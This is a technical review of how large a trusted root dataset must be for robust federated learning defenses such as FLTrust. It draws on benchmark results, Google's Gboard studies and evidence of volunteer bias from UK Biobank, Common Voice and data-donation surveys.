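Quadrupling the trusted sample halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In the paper's MNIST test, 500 clients held about 120 images each and the server held 50. Raising the server's sample to 200 would lower the bound by about 30%. The formula suggests the size of a typical client's dataset as a rough target for the trusted sample, because beyond that point the clients' own noise dominates. Malicious clients raise the bound, which is 2.2 times as large when only 20% of clients are honest as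 when all are.

Liu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, so a better algorithm cannot make up for a much smaller trusted sample. The bound holds at least while the trusted sample is not much larger than a client's dataset.

Earlier methods such as Zeno reportedly have an error that is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of model parameters. For Google's 2018 next-word model, with 1.4 million parameters, that factor is about 1,200. Removing it requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to d/α, where α is the fraction of clients that are honest. With half the clients honest, the next-word model would need on the order of 2.8 million clients per round, whereas Google's English model for Gboard used 6,500 phones.

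The theorem also requires that all client and server examples come from one distribution and that the attacker not know the trusted sample. Real clients do not meet the first condition, and a panel of volunteers might meet neither.

The method still worked on a small neural network with about 25,000 parameters, far more than the theorem allows for 500 clients. With 80% of clients malicious and 50 trusted images, it generally beat both Zeno and training on the 50 images alone. However, the attackers sent only random or reversed gradients, which a hundred noisy examples should be able to catch.

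### Larger samples, and samples padded with synthetic records

In January 2026, Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the root dataset shrinks, even when it still has thousands of examples. They tested BR-DRAG, the method that shifts a client's update toward the reference, with 2,000 to 6,000 root examples. The 40 clients had very uneven data, and some sent randomly scaled updates. Ten clients took part in each round.

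This seems to contradict the Grad-BANT result, but the two methods use the reference differently. BR-DRAG builds it into the model. It replaces each client's update with

(1 − λ) × (the update, rescaled to the reference's length) + λ × (the reference)

where λ = 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity) in these experiments. For a client with a cosine of 0.35, λ is 0.33, so about a third of what enters the average is the server's own reference, noise included. A method that does this needs a more accurate reference than one that only ranks clients.

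A larger root dataset doesn't necessarily make the reference less noisy in any one round, either. Clients in this experiment took five training steps of ten images each per round. If the server did the same, each reference came from 50 images, whatever the size of the root dataset. With 6,000 examples instead of 2,000, the server reuses each one less often, so its errors differ more from round to round and are more likely to average out. With only a hundred examples, the server would go through the whole set every two rounds and repeat the same errors throughout training.

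Xiao and colleagues also corrupted 75 to 300 examples (2.5% to 10%) in a root dataset of 3,000. Accuracy fell as the corrupted share rose. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG still did about as well as FLTrust with a clean root dataset. In a sample of 100, 5% is only five examples, and one careless or hostile contributor could supply all of them.

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) supplements a small real sample with synthetic data. It starts with 1% of the training data as real root examples. The server models how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns correlate, then generates new records with the same patterns. By default, it adds enough to bring the root dataset to 5% of the training data.

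The method also tests clients for fairness. It multiplies a clipped cosine score, like FLTrust's, by a penalty that grows with the difference in true-positive rates between two groups. In the Adult dataset of census records, the model predicts whether a person has a high income, and the penalty depends on the difference between the shares of high-earning women and men whom the model identifies correctly.

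Li and colleagues varied the root dataset from 1% to 10% of the total while some attackers damaged accuracy and others falsified the recorded sex in their data. Accuracy and fairness both improved as the root dataset grew. Li and colleagues call the fairness gains above 4% marginal, but with attackers present, the difference between the groups still fell from about 0.07 at 4% to about 0.01 at 10%.

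However, only the first 1% was real at every size, so the test does not show what more volunteers would contribute. Generated records can smooth out a small sample, but the server cannot learn from them about kinds of people missing from that sample. Encouragingly, the method needed little real data. If the experiment used the standard version of Adult, with about 49,000 records, 1% is fewer than 500 people, each of whom supplied a single record.

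A sample large enough to protect accuracy may still be too small to protect fairness. On Adult, with uneven data and no attack, FLTrust's accuracy was within 0.3 points of plain averaging's, but its difference in true-positive rates was 0.248, compared with 0.055 for plain averaging. Part of the difficulty is that small samples contain very few people from small groups. If high-earning women make up 4% of a sample of 400 people, the server has data on 16 of them, and a rate measured on 16 people has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. That is larger than the 7-point difference GuardFed was meant to reduce.

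### Scoring clients by loss

Zeno (2018) scores updates using the loss the server measures on its trusted examples. For small updates this is close to comparing directions, since the fall in loss is approximately the inner product of the update and the reference. Liu and colleagues used that approximation when they tested Zeno. Grad-BANT's score has the same form, an inner product minus a penalty for length.

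Zeno requires the number of updates to discard as an input. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. The server measures every client model's loss on its trusted data and ranks the models from best to worst. It starts with the best model and averages in the next ones in order, as long as the loss of the average keeps falling. An earlier 2025 method from the same group split clients into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster and kept the low-loss one, but its guarantee required a known minimum number of honest clients.

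FedGreed's results varied widely across tests. When eight of ten clients flipped their labels and the data was mildly uneven, FedGreed still averaged 82.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, got 1.0%, even though it was given the number of attackers. With very uneven data and just three clients adding random noise, FedGreed averaged 19.4% and Multi-Krum 79.8%.

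A larger trusted sample would probably not have prevented that failure. The server already scored clients on 5,000 images, half of the benchmark's test set. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when each client has data from only a few classes, even an honest client's model does badly on a balanced test, so its loss can resemble that of a model spoiled by noise.

These results also don't show how loss-based scoring would work with a hundred examples. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points on 5,000 examples. Many honest updates differ by less than 4 points in accuracy, so a server with a hundred examples might seem unable to rank them.

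The server can compare clients more precisely by scoring them all on the same examples. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 76%. If the server tested them on separate samples of 100, the difference of 4 points would have a standard error of 5.9 points. On the same 100 examples, the ones that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the first model alone is right on 5% of examples and the second alone on 1%, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. Separate samples would have to be about six times as large to match that. Comparing loss instead of accuracy is usually more precise still, because loss also reflects changes in confidence that don't change the answer.

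Using the same examples throughout removes differences caused by drawing an easy or a hard set. But if the sample underrepresents some kind of user, every comparison is still biased in the same way.

The server should also keep some trusted examples out of the scoring. Updates selected for doing well on a particular hundred examples will tend to do better on those examples than on other data. A second hundred, used only for monitoring, would probably reveal a drop of 16 points like the one in the Grad-BANT test, and the operator could then return to an earlier model. With this second set included, the practical minimum is closer to 200 examples than 100.

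### What happens when classes are missing

Shestakov and colleagues also varied the contents of the sample while keeping it at 1,500 images. They used the same clients and attack as in their test of sample size.

| Trusted images | Best accuracy | Accuracy after the last round | Rounds to reach 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.840 | 0.835 | 22 |
| Grayscale | 0.831 | 0.831 | 28 |
| Strong augmentation | 0.761 | 0.761 | 63 |
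| Only 5 classes | 0.828 | 0.636 | 23 |
| Only 2 classes | 0.160 | 0.102 | never |

Removing the color made little difference. Strong augmentation, which distorts the images heavily, slowed training and kept the model from reaching 80% accuracy. Its best accuracy was lower than with 100 ordinary images, but the model did not deteriorate at the end. When half the classes were left out, accuracy reached a good level and then fell steeply, and the defense failed when the sample had only two classes.

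Missing classes do this damage because each training example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others. So a root dataset with no pictures of ships produces a reference update that makes the model less likely to predict "ship". An honest client with many pictures of ships sends an update that makes "ship" more likely, and it loses trust as a result.

In *XFED*, from April 2026, a similar gap in the root dataset hurts FLTrust more gradually. The test uses Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and a root dataset of 100 examples. A fifth of the clients are malicious and distort their updates without coordinating or knowing the server's defense. The second column follows from the bias probability, which is the share of root examples drawn from one chosen class, because each remaining example can cover at most one class.

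| Bias probability | Most classes the sample can contain | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy lost under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 73.91 | 8.83 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 71.52 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 68.50 | 10.25 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 61.90 | 14.82 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 60.22 | 17.11 |

The paper treats a bias probability of 0.1 as balanced, which is correct for ten classes. With 100 classes, a root dataset sampled at 0.1 lacks at least nine of them. FLTrust still came within a percentage point of plain averaging's 74.82% accuracy when there was no attack, so a root dataset can miss some classes without much harm. At 0.9, the root dataset contains at most 11 classes, and the model still classifies about 43% of examples correctly under attack.

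That is far better than the collapse Cao and colleagues saw with heavily skewed root datasets. The attack probably explains much of the difference. The attackers were a minority and knew nothing about FLTrust, while some of the attacks in the earlier tests pushed the model against the direction it would normally move. Operators should therefore not treat the Purchase figures as a worst case.

Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from BR-DRAG's root dataset. Accuracy fell but stayed above FLTrust's with a complete root dataset. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the paper is inconsistent about which dataset the test used. The text gives the dataset as CIFAR-100, where three classes are 3% of the total, but the caption to the results gives it as CIFAR-10, where they are 30%.

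A small random sample can easily miss a class. If a class makes up a share p of the data, the probability that n independent examples contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a class with a 1% share, this probability is 0.37 with 100 examples and 0.05 with 300. If there are 100 such classes, a sample of 100 will miss about 37 of them on average, and a sample of 300 will miss about five.

An operator that knows the classes in advance can avoid this by collecting a fixed number of examples from each, as Xiao and colleagues did. Their 3,000 root examples would come to 30 per class on CIFAR-100. An operator that depends on volunteers can set the same quotas, but it may wait a long time for someone who has examples of the rarest classes.

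### Three hundred examples from ten people

The formulas so far count independent examples, but real contributors are likely to give several each, and one person's examples resemble one another. Ten messages from the same phone share a vocabulary, a set of friends and perhaps a dialect, so the tenth adds less information than the first message from somebody new.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry as much information. If each person gives m examples and the total is N, it is

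N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same person. For 300 examples from ten people with ρ = 0.1, this gives 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 77. The next table spreads the same 300 examples over different numbers of people and then applies the earlier cosine formula with B = 400.

| People | Examples from each | Effective sample size | Expected cosine of the reference with the truth |
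|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3 | 250 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 100 | 28 | 0.25 |

Asking the same ten people for more examples soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/ρ. That limit is 100 when the correlation ρ is 0.1 and 33 when it is 0.3. These values are assumptions, and for gradients the correlation would differ from one direction to another, so an operator would have to estimate it from a pilot group. But for any positive correlation, it is better to recruit a hundred people who give three examples each than ten who give thirty each.

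None of the image tests can check this, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do not group their pictures by contributor. The problem does not arise in GuardFed's census data because it has one record per person.

Clustering also makes gaps in coverage more likely. Suppose only one person in a hundred has data from a certain class, such as words from a minority language. The probability that a sample includes none of these people is 0.05 with 300 contributors and 0.90 with ten, even if the ten supply just as many examples in total.

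## Gboard: what opted-in users gave and how it differed from what phones held

Benchmarks don't record who would have refused to contribute, so tests on them cannot show how consented data differs from everyone else's. A 2018 Google paper, *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, comes closer. Andrew Hard and colleagues trained the same next-word model for Gboard twice, once on text that users had agreed to send to Google and once on text that stayed on phones. The paper is about training, not scoring clients, but it shows, for one task, how a very large consented sample can differ from the data it stands in for.

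### Two collections of typed English

The server's text came from Gboard users in the United States who opted to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. Google cut the text into short phrases, logged each user only sporadically, and stripped out identifying information. Hard and colleagues then kept only the snippets that started at the beginning of a sentence. That left about 7.5 billion sentences averaging 4.1 words.

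The federated version used text stored on 1.5 million phones in North America. Each phone trained on about 400 sentences, for a total of 600 million. The server had 12.5 times as many. The phones stored text from other companies' apps as well as Google's, and did not truncate it.

| App type | Server logs | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 66% |
| Web input | 35% | 5% |
| Social media | not listed | 16% |
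| Long-form text | 5% | not listed |
| Other | not listed | 12% |

(The phone figures add up to 99% because of rounding.)

To turn the server's mix into the phones' mix, Google would have had to replace 30% to 35% of the text. Web input's share would have had to fall by 30 percentage points. The other five points depend on whether the phones' "other" category includes long-form text. It probably does, since the paper describes such text as less common on phones rather than absent. Either figure may understate the difference, because a chat in a Google app and a chat in a rival's app count as the same type.

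Weighting the snippets could correct part of this difference. If "other" and long-form text are the same category, each chat snippet would count 1.1 times, each web snippet 0.14 times and each long-form snippet 2.4 times. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, so 300 snippets weighted this way would be about as informative as 200 unweighted ones. Weighting could not make up for the missing social-media text, because the logs contain none. To get it, Google would have had to ask users to share text from other apps.

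### One model, three tests

Hard and colleagues measured recall, the share of words for which the model's first suggestion was correct. They tested both versions and Gboard's older model on server logs, on text stored on phones, and in live use.

| Test | Older model | Trained on server logs | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text on phones | 12.5% ± 0.2 | 15.0% ± 0.5 | 15.8% ± 0.3 |
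| Live use | 5.24% ± 0.02 | 5.76% ± 0.03 | 5.82% ± 0.03 |

(The live figures are lower partly because people often open the keyboard and type nothing.)

On the server logs, the two versions scored within 0.1 points of each other, which is within sampling error for a test set of 25,000 sentences, or about 100,000 words. They differed only on phones. The server-trained version scored 1.5 points lower on phones than on the logs, while the phone-trained version scored 0.6 lower and the older model 0.5 lower.

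If an operator monitors a defense with a second set of trusted examples from the same volunteers, that set will have the same gaps as the scoring set and will not reveal them. The operator also needs some measurement from the clients themselves, such as the aggregate recall that Google collected from phones.

The skew came from the rules for collecting the text, which excluded other companies' apps and cut sentences short. More text collected under the same rules would have had the same skew, because a larger sample reduces only random error, and with 7.5 billion sentences there was hardly any left.

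The skew may not explain the whole difference in recall. The server version was trained with plain gradient descent and the federated version with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Hard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not exactly apples to apples". Federated training also used only phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Their owners may type differently from other users, and the test on phones may have favored the version trained on similar phones.

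The two versions also performed about the same in live use. The phone-trained version's recall was 1% higher in relative terms, and users clicked on the two versions' suggestions 2.35% and 2.36% of the time. It made little difference that a third of the sample's text came from the wrong kinds of app, presumably because most English is the same in a search box as in a chat.

### What the same skew would do to a reference update

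A skewed sample could do more harm when a server uses it to score clients, and the harm would probably come late in training. Write g_chat for the average update that chat text produces, and likewise for the other types. With long-form text again counted as "other", the phones' average update is

0.66 g_chat + 0.05 g_web + 0.16 g_social + 0.12 g_other

and the server's reference update is

0.60 g_chat + 0.35 g_web + 0.05 g_other

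Early in training, the four updates point in similar directions, so the two sums agree even though their weights differ. Once the model fits the phones' text as well as it can, the phones' sum is zero. Subtracting it from the reference leaves

0.30 g_web − 0.06 g_chat − 0.16 g_social − 0.07 g_other

The reference now gives higher scores to clients whose text resembles web searches. An honest phone with mostly social-media text would tend to get a negative score, and FLTrust would drop its update. This would happen even with unlimited snippets, since the calculation involves no sampling error.

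FLTrust's rescaling would limit the damage somewhat. The two versions of the model performed similarly, so the leftover reference is probably short, and the model would drift only slowly toward web text. But the score depends only on direction, so a short reference would exclude honest clients as much as a long one, and an attacker whose updates resemble web text would gain influence. This calculation assumes that each type of text is the same in the logs as on the phones. Google has not published a test of it.

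Bonawitz and colleagues recommend federated learning for cases where the data on devices is more relevant than the data on servers. In those same cases, a server will have the most trouble assembling a representative root dataset.

### Emoji predictions

Google made a similar comparison a year later in *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (Ramaswamy, Mathews and colleagues, 2019), using a model for predicting when to offer an emoji and which of 100 to offer. The server version learned from about 370 million snippets that users had opted to share from selected apps. The federated version learned from text on phones in the United States and Canada.

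On the server logs, the server version was better at judging when an emoji was wanted. It scored 0.898 against the federated version's 0.863, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On phones, the federated version was better at choosing the emoji, with 25.6% correct against 23.9%. In live use, it raised the number of emoji shared by 5.5%, compared with 3.6% for the server version.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think the federated version scored lower on the logs because short snippets from selected apps do not represent what people type. That is plausible, but the tests on logs and phones measured different skills, so they do not prove that the ranking on the logs was wrong. Training may also have lowered the federated version's score, because it left out 99% of the examples without emoji, which could have made the model worse at predicting when to offer none.

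A small random sample may also contain too few emoji to be useful. In the emoji logs, about 11 million of the 370 million snippets, or 3%, had an emoji. At that rate, a root dataset of 300 random snippets would include about nine with emoji, for a model that chooses among 100 emoji. An operator would need to select for snippets with emoji, then correct for that selection when judging whether the model offers emoji too often.

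### Phones can misrepresent their users too

Text on phones is closer to real use than server logs are, but it also has gaps. *Jointly Learning from Decentralized (Federated) and Centralized Data to Mitigate Distribution Shift* (Augenstein, Partridge and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera app that detects smiles. People tend to delete portraits in which nobody smiles, so their phones hold few examples of unsmiling faces. A model may also train on expensive phones and then run on cheap ones.

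They propose adding examples from a server. They simulated this with photographs of celebrities, treating each celebrity as a phone that held only smiling portraits and putting the unsmiling ones on the server. All three of their methods for combining the two sources produced a far more accurate classifier than training on the phones alone.

The same server data would make a poor root dataset. A model trained only on unsmiling faces learns to answer "not smiling", so the reference update would point away from every honest phone's update. Data for scoring phones' updates has to resemble the data on the phones, but server data is most useful for training when it supplies what the phones lack, so an operator that needs server data for both purposes should keep two samples.

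The data also depends on which phones take part. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* gives figures for a Japanese keyboard model trained on Google's older system. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available, but only 8.5 million contributed. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected. Google's newer system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. According to the paper, most of the available phones that sent nothing had no eligible data.

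A root dataset that matched the first group of phones might not match the second, even with the same app and language. An operator that changes how it selects clients should therefore recheck its trusted sample.

### How voluntary the snippets were

Hard and colleagues say the server logs came from users who "have opted to share". The setting was probably "Share snippets". *Keyboard*, a page in Sony's manual for its displays, says this setting sends Google "snippets of what and how you type in Google apps".

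*Configure Gboard Privacy (Google Keyboard)*, a guide the technology site gHacks published when Gboard arrived on Android, lists snippet sharing among the settings that were on by default. Google may have asked for permission during setup, or changed the default before it collected the text for the 2018 study. But if many users just left the setting on, the logs are a poor guide to what people would deliberately volunteer. A sample that required an active choice would probably be smaller and more unusual.

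Google seems to have dropped the "Share snippets" setting in 2019. *Gboard v8.2 prepares to remove Make A GIF*, a 2019 examination of the app's code, reports that the setting had apparently gone and that a switch for federated learning would probably replace it. Such examinations involve guesswork, but this one is consistent with Google's later help page *Fix problems with Gboard*, which says that Google does not receive anything users type apart from searches.

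Google now pretrains its keyboard models on public and synthetic text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes asking a large language model to turn web articles into phone conversations, or to invent a chat between family members. Pretraining on this text raised next-word accuracy by a relative 22.8% over pretraining on ordinary web text. Further training on users' phones still improved the model significantly.

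Synthetic text would be a convenient root dataset, since anyone at the company could inspect it and no user would have to share a message, but Xu and Zhang report that public data and developers' knowledge do not fully capture how people type on phones. For one feature, they use small models trained on phones to give more weight to synthetic examples that resemble users' text. This would be risky for a root dataset, because malicious phones could influence this weighting and so help set the standard the server uses to judge them.

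### Google's terms for donated speech

Google still asks people who dictate to donate audio. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, donation is voluntary, and donors can stop at any time. A clip lasts up to 15 seconds, or 25 if it includes silence or unrecognized sound. Google keeps it for up to 18 months, does not link it to the donor or the donor's account, and uses it only to improve speech technology. Human reviewers may listen to or transcribe it.

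Federated learning, by contrast, is on by default, and Google may use it to learn from people who decline to donate. If donated clips became a root dataset, the people who agreed to donate would set the standard for a much larger group who had only left federated learning on. How much the two groups differ depends on who tends to volunteer.

Labels would be easy to obtain. In speech recognition, the label is the transcript, and one person could transcribe 300 clips of 15 seconds each (75 minutes of audio) in a few days. Google says on its page about speech models that people annotate only some of the clips it collects and that software can annotate others. A root dataset should use only the human transcripts, because if the model under attack produced the labels, the server would be checking the model against its own mistakes.

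Google would have to replace about 17 clips a month to keep a sample of 300 under an 18-month limit. If it collected them all at once, they would expire together, and the clients' scores might change abruptly when a new set took over. Staggered collection avoids this and keeps the sample up to date with new words. But once the old clips are gone, nobody can rerun the scoring to find out why the server rejected a client two years earlier.

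The most awkward term is that the clips are not linked to accounts. This protects donors' privacy, but it also prevents donors from retrieving their clips or singling them out for deletion, although they can stop giving more. Whether this satisfies the rules on withdrawing consent is a legal question. Google also could not look up whether 300 clips came from 300 people or from ten. With the correlation assumed earlier, 300 clips from ten people would be equivalent to only 77 independent examples. If one donor turned out to be an attacker, Google could not use account records to find that person's other clips.

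A phone could limit its own donations to, for instance, three clips. This would keep a few enthusiasts from dominating the sample, and it wouldn't require identifying anyone, though an attacker with many phones could still donate from each. To be able to remove one person's clips later, Google would have to attach the same random label to all of them, and donors would have to agree to that.

Google also invites volunteers to read supplied text aloud, and lets them review, delete or re-record a clip before they submit it. As with prompted typing, Google knows the label in advance, but the recordings are likely to be cleaner than real dictation, in which people hesitate, walk around or talk over traffic.

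### Whether Google could score clients with such a sample

None of these documents describes Google using opted-in text, donated speech or any other trusted sample to score clients' updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that Google's older system averaged updates immediately and did not log them or give anyone access to individual ones, which would have made such scoring difficult. In June 2023, Google launched a next-word model for US English that also used secure aggregation.

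In the newer system, phones upload encrypted training data, and approved programs inside enclaves decrypt it and do the training. Because phones no longer compute updates, an attacker cannot write one directly but can still send false training data. FLTrust did worse against this kind of attack in the *SoK* benchmark.

Scoring would be technically easier than before. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* explains that a program can load outside information while it runs. If that information included a root dataset, the program could compare each phone's contribution with the reference inside the enclave, where Google's staff cannot see it. Google publishes the program's code but not necessarily the information it loads, so attackers could read the scoring rule without seeing the trusted examples. That secrecy is valuable when the sample is small, because an attacker who knows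 the examples can exploit the noise in the reference.

Differential privacy would complicate the design. Google adds noise so that a trained model comes out nearly the same with or without any one user's data. This already limits the harm a single phone can do, but it helps much less against thousands of phones acting together. The amount of noise needed depends on how far one user can change the result. Because FLTrust's weights are relative, adding or removing one phone changes the weight of every other phone. Google would have to account for that effect, or use fixed weights, before it could make the same privacy guarantee.

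## Who agrees to give data: UK Biobank and Common Voice

The skew in Gboard's server logs came mostly from Google's rules about which apps and sentences to collect. A volunteer panel has its own skew, because people who agree to take part differ from people who refuse or never reply. To measure this volunteer bias, researchers need information about the people who did not take part, and UK Biobank, a British health study, kept a record of them.

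### Half a million volunteers out of nine million

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank posted invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centers. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 503,317 of them enrolled, or 5.45%. At that rate, recruiting a panel of 300 would take about 5,500 invitations.

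In the least deprived areas, 8.3% of people accepted UK Biobank's invitation to join, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. Older people and women were also more likely to join. Participants were healthier than the general population. Among women aged 45 to 54, 2.4% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.3% in a national survey, and 11% smoked, compared with 20%. At ages 70 to 74, the participants' death rate was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women.

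Ethnicity seems to be an exception in a simple comparison with the census. White people made up 94.6% of participants, almost the same as in the 2001 census (94.5%) and a little more than in the 2011 census (91.3%). But the assessment centers were mostly in cities. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison by restricting the 2011 census to people of eligible age who lived near a center.

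| Characteristic | People eligible for an invitation | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| In poor health, by their own account | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Unemployed | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Home owner | 73.6% | 89.9% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| Ethnicity other than white | 11.2% | 5.4% |

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Fry and colleagues argue that participants need not be representative for such a sample to show how an exposure such as smoking relates to disease. Van Alten and colleagues found that volunteering distorts relationships between variables as well as averages. In the census, people born before 1950 were more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the participants they were slightly less likely to, presumably because older people in poor health tended to stay at home.

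A root dataset drawn from these volunteers would contain the same error. Suppose a federated model predicts poor health from age. Honest clients' data would raise its estimate for older people, while the volunteers' data would lower it slightly. The server would then penalize honest clients for correct updates to that parameter.

### Who records clips for Common Voice

Mozilla's Common Voice is closer to what a dictation app might collect. Volunteers read supplied sentences aloud, and, as Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, explain, the project also relies on the crowd to check the recordings. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 2.57 million English clips from 99,724 speakers. (Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* announces a version 26.0, which added 598 hours across all languages, probably too little to change the English mix much.)

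Only 22% of the speakers stated a gender, but they recorded 61% of the clips. Of those clips, 71% came from men and 29% from women. Among clips whose speakers gave an age, 69% came from people under 40 and about 1% from people aged 70 or over. The most common recorded accents are those of the United States (22.2% of all clips), England (7.9%), India and its neighbors (5.9%), Canada (3.8%), Australia (2.7%) and Scotland (2.6%).

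A few people who record many clips can make a small group look large. England has about ten times Scotland's population but only three times as many clips, because 267 Scottish speakers recorded about 255 clips each. If two clips from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, the 68,091 Scottish clips carry about as much information as 2,600 independent clips.

It would be natural to expect a speech recognizer trained on these clips to make more errors on women. Mozilla's datasheet has no error rates by group, and results from other speech collections are mixed:

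- *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites research that links bias in recognition to a shortage of female speech in the training data.
- *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports more word errors for men in every analysis, although the difference was often too small to be statistically significant.
- *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found no consistent gap between men and women in three collections, and more errors for women with one model in a fourth.
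- In *AfriBED* (2026), the models recognized men better in Bemba and women better in Nyanja. They recognized native speakers better than non-native speakers in both languages.

An operator therefore has to measure the error for each group to find which one a model serves worst, because a headcount doesn't show this. Measuring this is difficult when 78% of the speakers have not stated a gender.

### Who donates data from a phone

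A keyboard company would be asking for data that is already on people's phones. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025) made a similar request in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*. They asked people aged 50 and over in a Dutch survey panel, recruited by random sampling, for their phones' records of daily steps or distance traveled. Of 2,086 people, 606 (29%) were willing and 256 (12%) sent usable data.

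The share of highly educated people was 17 percentage points higher among donors than in the whole sample, and the share in paid work was 23 points higher. Donors were also younger, more often male, and in better health. The most common reasons for refusing were expected technical trouble (27% of answers) and a wish to protect privacy (21%). Showing people an example of the data they would be sending made them 5 points less likely to agree, so an operator that explains its request well may get a smaller panel.

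Rates were similar for more personal data. In *From Surveys to Digital Traces* (Mulder, 2026), 19% of 4,800 members of the same Dutch panel consented to donate data from WhatsApp group chats, and 10% of the 4,800 donated it. In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026), Wedel and Ohme offered Germans €5 for data from a first platform and €3 for each additional one. Of 2,318 people, 12.8% donated some data.

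Wedel and Ohme also let donors delete entries before sending them, and 13.5% did. They mostly removed searches, comments and other users' names, often in bulk, and seldom deleted records that consisted only of links. Such deletions would cause the most trouble for a keyboard company, which needs the text that people typed.

Some requests do much better. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 people in a Swiss survey agreed to donate data for a civic AI project. Another 79 people had dropped out, however, and the donors made up 65% of everyone who started the survey. The Dutch iPhone and Android owners had to follow between 9 and 17 steps to retrieve their data. A keyboard app could require only a single tap, so it might well get more than 12%.

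Donors' peculiarities may matter less in social research than in federated learning. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, reports a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose project invited about 4,600 people from a random sample and received data from 500. The donors had more education, better digital skills and more trust in science. The relationships between people's attributes and their online behavior were still often similar to those in the full sample, though some changed direction. De León concluded that the differences were too small to undermine most inferences. That is reassuring for a social scientist who studies a few relationships across a population, but a federated server has a harder task because it uses the sample to judge individual clients, including those least like the donors.

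### How a proportionate sample can shut out a minority

Suppose 90 of 100 honest clients send updates that all point in one direction, and the other 10 send updates that point 80° away. The minority might write in another dialect or treat a different kind of patient. If the root dataset comes only from the majority, FLTrust gives each minority client a trust score of cos 80°, or about 0.17.

Adding the minority to the root dataset at its true share of 10% helps surprisingly little. If the two groups' average updates have length 1, the reference update is 0.9 times the majority's plus 0.1 times the minority's, and its length is 0.923. A minority client then scores

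(0.9 × 0.174 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.923 = 0.28

| Root dataset | Majority client's score | Minority client's score | Minority's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.9% |
| 10% minority | 0.99 | 0.28 | 3.0% |
| Half and half | 0.77 | 0.77 | 10.0% |

The reference is an average, so if one example in ten comes from the minority, the reference turns only 6° toward the minority. Each client's score then measures how well its update agrees with that average. A small group therefore loses influence in two ways: its few examples in the reference lower its clients' scores, and it has few clients to send updates. Under plain averaging, only the small number of clients would limit its influence, and it would have 10% of the weight.

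A poisoned update that scores 0.5 carries as much weight as 2.9 minority clients when the root dataset comes only from the majority, and as much as 1.8 when the dataset represents both groups proportionately. The minority group would have to supply about 28% of the root dataset for one of its clients to carry as much weight as that poisoned update.

These scores are for a round in which the two groups' average updates are equally long. The majority's average update shrinks as the model fits the majority better. Once it is a ninth as long as the minority's, the minority's 10% of the examples influences the reference as much as the majority's 90%, and the minority's score rises to 0.77. A proportionate sample can therefore make the minority's updates count again late in training, which a sample without the minority cannot do.

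By the time the correction comes, the true part of the reference has shrunk to about a sixth of its original length. If the sampling noise has stayed the same, the server needs about 36 times as many examples to find the direction equally well.

### FLTrust when clients' data is uneven

In *FedIDM*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (April 2026) tested FLTrust on photographs they divided unevenly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. A high setting gives all clients a similar mix of classes, and a low one leaves many clients with only a few. Their setting of 0.5 makes the data clearly uneven but not extremely so. In 500 of the 1,000 training rounds, half of the participating clients were malicious.

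The table gives the range of test error over three attacks. FedIDM is the defense that Yang and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FedIDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 82–90% | 34–76% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 broad classes | 95% | 88–95% | 36–40% | 16–17% |
| Tiny-20 (small photographs in 20 classes) | 95% | 89–95% | 47–49% | 27–28% |

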